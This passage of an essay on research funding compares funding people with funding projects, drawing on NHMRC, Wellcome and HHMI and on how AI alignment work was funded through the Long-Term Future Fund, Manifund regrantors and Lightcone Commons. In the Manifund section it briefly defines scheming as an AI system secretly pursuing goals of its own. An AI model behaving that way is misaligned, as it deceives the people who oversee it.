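The rule has done what it was meant to do. In 2026 women and non-binary applicants won 53 senior grants and men won 51. The 2025 totals were also almost equal, with 53 women, 54 men and two people in neither category, but the individual levels were not balanced. NHMRC's *Text descriptions of graphs on the Gender Equity 2024–25 Report Card* shows that 30 men and 15 women won grants at the top level, while 38 women and 24 men won them across the two levels below.

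From the 2027 round, each of the three senior levels has its own competition and budget. NHMRC wants mid-career researchers to compete only with their peers. In 2026, 23.2 per cent of applications at the top level succeeded, compared with 10.5 per cent at the lowest senior level.

The Australian rule can correct a known imbalance between groups the funder tracks, but it doesn't help the funder find talented people of either sex whose records are too thin to rank near the cut-off.

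### Wellcome's two changes of direction

In 2009, the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, announced that it would phase out its Project and Programme grants, worth about £110 million a year, in favour of Investigator Awards for individual scientists (Corbyn, 2009, *A Wellcome break from the funding treadmill*). Panels would interview applicants and judge their track record and the importance of their research question. Awards would typically last three to seven years.

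Sir Mark Walport, then Wellcome's director, called detailed proposals a *folie à deux*, a madness that researcher and funder share, because scientists meticulously describe a project they will probably never complete as planned. He also thought that people on three-year grants choose safe work that will yield a paper in time for the next application. Wellcome had a separate strand for mid-career scientists so that they wouldn't compete with veterans, and Australia now does something similar.

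In the early 2020s Wellcome changed its schemes again. Its *Discovery research* describes three open schemes for different career stages, with larger and longer grants than before. In *Our new funding will support bold and creative discovery research*, Dunn, then the director of discovery research, wrote that the old routes had been a confusing maze, especially for people not "in the system". The new schemes would support bold research ideas, count contributions other than publications, and recognise researchers who didn't fit the usual British career track.

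This was a partial move back towards projects. The grants are still long and flexible, but Wellcome now says it supports research ideas, and an applicant turned down for a Discovery Award may apply once more "for the same project" (Dementia Researcher's *Wellcome Discovery Awards*). Wellcome's stated reasons concern simplicity and access. They don't include any finding about whether the Investigator Awards had produced better science, so the change is weak evidence about whether Walport was right.

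### Early winners keep winning

When funders judge people by their track records, those who won earlier competitions also have an advantage in later ones. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect: people who already have recognition or money find it easier to get more.

Vincent Traag of Leiden University led a recent study of more than 109,000 applications to six funders, including CIHR, Wellcome and Luxembourg's national research fund, the FNR. Researchers who won early-career funding were substantially more likely to win later grants, according to a summary by the FNR. The study found only limited support for the idea that an early rejection spurs people to do better work. Some rejected applicants later produced highly cited papers, but probably because the ones who tried again were stronger to begin with.

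Early winners could keep winning simply because they are better, so it is more informative to compare people just above and just below the cut-off, who should be about equally good. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes one such study, in which narrow winners later received more than twice as much funding as narrow losers, partly because the losers stopped competing. In the United States, narrowly missing an R01 early in a career predicted a more than 10 per cent chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019, *Early-career setback and future career impact*).

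Early winners can get more grants later even if reviewers don't favour them. This happened in FNR's data on 1,263 applications, although earlier funding did not lead to higher review scores. FNR takes the scores as a sign that its reviewers mainly judge proposals, not reputations. It now gives certificates to applicants whose proposals deserved funding but did not fit within its budget, hoping they will apply again.

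A scheme that scores track records has less protection against favouring past winners, because an earlier grant pays for the papers that earn points in the next round. In Australia's 2026 round, 25.1 per cent of previous Investigator Grant holders succeeded, and the published totals imply a rate of about 9.4 per cent for other applicants. Some of that gap must reflect ability, since the earlier panels were presumably not choosing at random, and the higher success rate at the top level may also explain some of it. But early funding doesn't always lead to better research. In a British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, early grants led to more research income later but no other difference in academic output overall, although women who won gained citations compared with women who lost. A panel that treats past grants as proof of merit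 may therefore be rewarding a narrow win from ten years earlier.

### Two problems of legibility

Legibility is how easily an outsider can check a person's merit, or a funder's reasons, from what is written down. Panels tend to miss people whose merit is not legible, such as a teenager with no publications, a self-taught programmer, or a scientist who spent ten years in industry. Personal judgement can find such people, but nobody else can check the funder's reasons.

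Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. If NHMRC wanted to fund more people without track records, it could tell reviewers to give 70 points for promise, but rejected applicants could then no longer see why they were rejected, and reviewers could more easily favor people like themselves. If Emergent Ventures wanted to answer critics, it could publish criteria, have several people score each applicant and explain its refusals. Cowen would then need reasons that others could verify, which could favor applicants with publications, because a publication is much easier to verify than a good impression from a half-hour Zoom call.

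Personal judgement also has blind spots. A programme that people hear about through one man's blog and his previous winners will miss able people who know neither. Cowen concedes that Rajagopalan can relate to applicants in India in ways he couldn't, and in 2022 he announced extra money to find AI researchers in emerging economies (EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures*). More judges with different tastes would find more kinds of people, but each one's judgement would be as hard to check as Cowen's. They would often know the applicants too, a conflict of interest that NHMRC's rules restrict and that AI safety funders have had to face.

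Wider publicity might reach more people, but the lamplight essay warns that it could also turn the grant into a badge for conventional high achievers. The essay suggests that Cowen could keep them away by becoming less legible or more offensive to them, though it admits that both have obvious drawbacks. Either would also make the programme harder for a talented outsider to find and understand.

A funder can make its results easier to check without explaining each decision. Cowen could keep a list of everyone he rejects and, ten years later, have someone compare their careers with the winners'. That wouldn't tell a rejected 17-year-old why they were turned down, and some of the difference would come from the grant itself. But if the people he rejected had done just as well, it would be hard to keep crediting his skill at spotting talent.

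## How has the rule been used to pay for alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the 2010s, few established institutions worked on this, researchers had not agreed on methods, and most applicants had published little. Early funders therefore relied heavily on judgements about the people applying.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It relied on a few part-time managers rather than a panel that scored track records, as Australia's does, because such a panel would have had little to score. Most of the managers spent the rest of their working week on AI safety or related causes.

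### The grant to John Wentworth

In November 2019 the fund gave John Wentworth $30,000 to build "a theory of abstraction for embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and a theory of abstraction would explain which details of that world the agent can safely ignore. The published plan was one line long and added only that he would use real-world systems to get quick feedback.

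Oliver Habryka, in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), explained why the fund supported Wentworth. Wentworth had attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers were excited by the directions he proposed. Several alignment researchers had written him strong testimonials. He had also posted his ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and the serious replies from leading researchers were "one of the main reasons for this grant".

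Habryka didn't argue that the theory would work or explain how it would make AI safer. But two of his three reasons concern how experts received Wentworth's ideas, so the decision wasn't based on character alone. Habryka also said the managers had been too busy to write at their usual length, so they may have thought harder about the plan than two sentences suggest.

The same round gave $471,000 to 15 recipients, and some of the other grants were tied more closely to a specific project than this one, and some less. Daniel Demski also got $30,000, and his write-up quotes a paragraph of his application that lays out the argument of a paper on decision theory step by step. Vojtěch Kovařík got $43,000 to spend a year visiting research organisations and trying out directions, which is much closer to funding a person. Joe Collman got $10,000 mostly because Habryka trusted David Krueger, the researcher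 who would guide him, and thought it worth paying Collman to work on whatever Krueger considered important.

Two years later, the fund's managers recommended that a private funder give Wentworth another $50,000, and EA Funds' *December 2021* report listed this among the grants that had looked most exciting in advance. The stated purpose was now his "AI alignment research", with no particular theory named. The managers evidently still thought well of him, but a second grant recommended by the same fund is weak evidence that the first one succeeded.

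Some other 2019 grantees are easy to trace. Collman won a renewal in 2020. Roam Research, a note-taking company that received $20,000, soon raised money from investors. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who received $19,000 to study how people find their way in unfamiliar fields, now evaluates grants herself. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the fund's grantees with the applicants it turned down, so these cases can't show whether the managers chose well or whether the grantees would have done as well without the money.

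### Small grants and short horizons

According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. An HHMI appointment is worth roughly 260 times as much, partly because it pays for a whole laboratory for seven years, while many of the fund's grants paid one person for a year or less.

| Funder | Size of award |
|---|---|
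| Manifund's regrantors | About $15,000 on average |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $42,000 on average |
| Transformative AI Fund (its successor at EA Funds) | Typically below $150,000, rarely above $300,000 |
| HHMI | About $11 million over seven years |

The fund also handled failure differently. In a public question-and-answer session, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers (2020) said they backed projects that would probably not work out, but would not renew a grant that clearly wasn't working. Most grants to individuals paid for a change of career or a one-off project, so Adam Gleave, one of the managers, did not expect most of them to lead to a second grant. The fund could absorb many failures because it had a large portfolio, but a grantee whose only project failed had to find another income.

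In Manso's model, the threat of losing funding pushes people back towards safe work. The Investigators in the HHMI study pulled ahead only after four or five years, by which time someone on one-year grants would have faced several renewals. The HHMI results are therefore poor evidence for grants like Wentworth's. They might suggest that experts can spot talented people, but they cannot show that one year of freedom has the same effect as seven years.

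Dan Braun, an AI safety researcher, made a related complaint in *Dan Braun's Shortform* in May 2026 (Braun, 2026). He wished that the typical safety researcher would choose more ambitious problems, and blamed "job and funding incentives" for their caution. He offered no measurements, though Manso's model would predict this behavior.

Short grants do offer a cheap way to find out who is good. Gleave pointed out that employers avoid promising but risky candidates because firing people damages morale. A grant lets such a candidate build a portfolio that employers can judge before hiring. Used this way, the money mostly improves the later selection of researchers, and it matters less whether freedom improves their research.

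One of the fund's managers suggested an approach closer to HHMI's when asked how to spend $1 billion. The manager would find the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future and give each at least $10 million to build an organisation around themselves. At the time, supporting just three organisations at $500,000 a year would have used almost all of the fund's budget.

### Backing a judge of researchers

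Habryka funded Collman because he trusted Krueger, so he was relying on Krueger's judgement of research as much as on Collman. Some funders do this systematically by choosing people for their judgement and letting them decide where the money goes.

Manifund, a website for charitable funding, applies the rule by giving chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget to award as they see fit. By mid-2026 its 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Projects received about $25,000 on average, often from several regrantors.

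Manifund's regrantors have used this freedom to fund organisations and teams more than lone researchers. Between April 2025 and June 2026 they gave out about $2.0 million, more than half of it to eight organisations and teams. The largest share, $365,000 from five regrantors, went to Forethought, a group that studies how society could manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the regrantors, had intended to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. But he then gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the AI Alignment Forum and an events venue.

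They cite both people and projects in their published reasons. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, largely because he and his colleagues thought its leader was exceptionally competent. Ethan Perez judged Forethought by its track record and supported it because its work had opened up new areas in his own research.

The S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses, combines several judges instead of giving each a separate budget. The fund's round for 2025 recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that opens the same method to other funders. It works like this:

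1. Evaluators read the applications and rank the projects. They also estimate how much each project should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.
2. They debate their rankings and revise them, while the funders can watch.
3. Funders rank the evaluators in the same way. One might follow Alice until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's, and then divide money between them. Funders can also rank projects directly.
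4. When several funders want to support the same project, the software splits the cost in proportion to their budgets.

Suppose a funder with $10 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $5 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one. The second funder then pays the last $50,000 alone, so it gives about $83,000 in total.

The method saves funders time. Habryka recommends about 50 hours for a funder who wants to assess organisations directly, ten for one who needs to get to know the evaluators, and two or three for one who already trusts an evaluator.

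Funders still have to recognise good people, however, because they now have to choose good evaluators. Evaluators' grants may take years to show results, so someone who spends ten hours reading their debates may mainly learn who argues well. Evaluators also earn 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, whether or not the grants succeed. Lightcone Commons has a partial remedy for a separate group, direct grantors, who can make grants without waiting for a round. It encourages funders to increase the budgets of direct grantors whose past grants turned out well.

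It is also hard to predict how evaluators will choose just from knowing that a funder backed them. Applicants to Lightcone Commons say what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved. Evaluators can weigh these answers however they like, and can ignore who is involved.

### A record that belonged to its managers

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 with about $3.7 million left to distribute. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained in the EA Funds announcement that few others had been making AI safety grants when it started, but several funders now ran large programmes. He and his colleagues also had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals, including some he had been keenest on, created legal work and risk for the charity that housed the fund. Over time he had begun to consider only grants the charity could easily handle.

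EA Funds could have given the name to new managers, but Parikh decided against it because he thought the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and a new team would have started with a reputation it had not earned. This is a drawback of relying on personal judgement. Emergent Ventures has a similar problem because it depends just as heavily on Cowen.

The managers set aside about a quarter of the remaining money to start the Transformative AI Fund, with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head. They kept control of the rest, most of it for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka expected funders to give that round $15 million to $25 million, including $10 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and about $5 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants.

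The new fund still gives money to individuals, but its founders think the field now has plenty of fellowships and courses for developing people and too few organisations that can hire them. They want to make it less risky to start one, and argue that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. The fund has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, and asks donors to judge it by them.

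### Objections, and how funders answer them

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers disagreed about whether independent researchers, who work on a grant outside any institution, could do great work. Gleave thought it was hard because an organisation provides structure and mentors, and he wanted a strong reason why no organisation would suit the applicant. Asya Bergal, another manager, favoured independent work more, partly because there were too few jobs for the talented people who wanted them. A participant in the discussion added that the founders of the existing safety organisations had also had no mentors in the field.

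That last reply has the same weakness as Capecchi's story, since people remember the founders who succeeded. The point about jobs is stronger, but it shows only that independent work is better than no work, which Gleave largely accepted. HHMI's Investigators don't settle the matter, because they had both freedom and a university around them. A funder could offer alignment researchers both by paying for a place in an existing group and letting them choose their work.

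Then there is favouritism. AI safety is a small field, and funders often know the applicants. A guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, writing in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), called conflicts of interest unavoidable, because the people with the most conflicts often know the most about an applicant. Excluding them would leave the decision to people who know less. The manager started by stepping aside over even small conflicts but later settled on looser rules:

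- Romantic partners: always step aside.
- Employers, employees and housemates: very likely step aside.
- Close friends: probably step aside.
- Other relationships: disclose them, but usually take part.

The manager also avoided becoming too friendly with grantees. These rules may stop the worst abuses, but neither they nor disclosure can help an able applicant whom none of the judges has met. When the fund sent money through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka runs and where he and Parikh are evaluators, Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter replied that the greater risk was bias in who received the money, since many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people giving it out.

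A harder problem for person-based funding is that a mistaken project can do harm. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few great successes to make up for the rest. Suppose five grants in a hundred each do 20 units of good and the other 95 do nothing. The total is 100 units of good, and the failures cost only money. But one project that did 100 units of harm would cancel all five successes.

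An alignment project might do harm by making AI systems more capable, or by drawing good people into a poor line of research. Buck Shlegeris, replying to Braun, thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their answers, had probably harmed the field in the second way, because of what its researchers could have done instead. Many would disagree, but if he is right, funding able people and letting them choose their research would not have prevented this harm.

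Funders can check for harm without giving up on person-based funding. On Lightcone Commons, for example, a funder can review a direct grantor's awards before the money goes out. But nobody can veto other people's grants. If nine evaluators think a project is dangerous and a tenth thinks it is excellent, a funder who trusts the tenth can still pay for it. Habryka intends this, because he wants people who disagree strongly to be able to use the same platform. The lack of a veto suits strange projects whose worst outcome is failure, but it is much riskier for projects that could hurt others.

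It can be hard to tell whether a funder has backed a person or a project. Wentworth's grant paid for his work on abstraction, but he would presumably have started with the same work if the fund had told him to do as he liked. The guest manager reported that most serious applications fail because of doubts about the applicants or their fit with the project, and judging "fit" means judging both the person and the project. A useful test is whether the funder would keep paying if the grantee dropped the original plan. That question may never come up during a grant of a year or less, so for many of these grants the distinction affects how funders choose more than what grantees may do.

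### Writing the plan first

In *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (2026), Sophie Kim, who is developing a course for AI safety grantmakers, proposes nearly the reverse of the rule. She argues that an ordinary application requires too much of one person, who has to work out what the field needs, design a project that meets the need, and show that they are the right person to run it. She would have specialists do the first two jobs and publish detailed plans. Funders would then look for someone to carry out each plan, and would only have to judge whether that person could do it.

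The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes in its Launch Sequence and $1,000 for ideas. Authors don't have to run the projects they propose, and the institute helps to find a leader and funders. Atlas Computing, a non-profit, wants to employ people full time to find and define problems that no organisation has taken on.

Kim's approach would make it easier to check a plan for harm before anyone becomes attached to it, and would open the field to people who can run a project but have no original research idea. Funders would still have to judge people, though more narrowly. A commenter on her post doubted they could do even that reliably, because referees have little reason to be honest and may never have seen the candidate do similar work. The same doubt applies to the testimonials behind Wentworth's grant. The commenter preferred to reward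 finished work, which is easier to judge, but a researcher without savings needs money to live on until the work is finished.

Such a system would mainly miss ideas that no strategist has had. The Transformative AI Fund takes applications from anyone for this reason, and expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. A funder in 2019 probably would not have advertised for someone to build a theory of abstraction. Kim's method seems better suited to work whose value is already clear, such as building a shared testing tool, than to research that must first find the right question.

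Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has recently moved somewhat in Kim's direction. Through *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders, it invites people to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The call starts with the problems but still needs people who can build organisations to solve them.

The British government's AI Security Institute relies more on proposals. It and its partners have £27 million for its Alignment Project, which the institute says drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals for full applications and announced 60 grantees. With that many institutions applying, a funder today has much less need to bet on individuals for lack of other options than the Long-Term Future Fund had in 2017.
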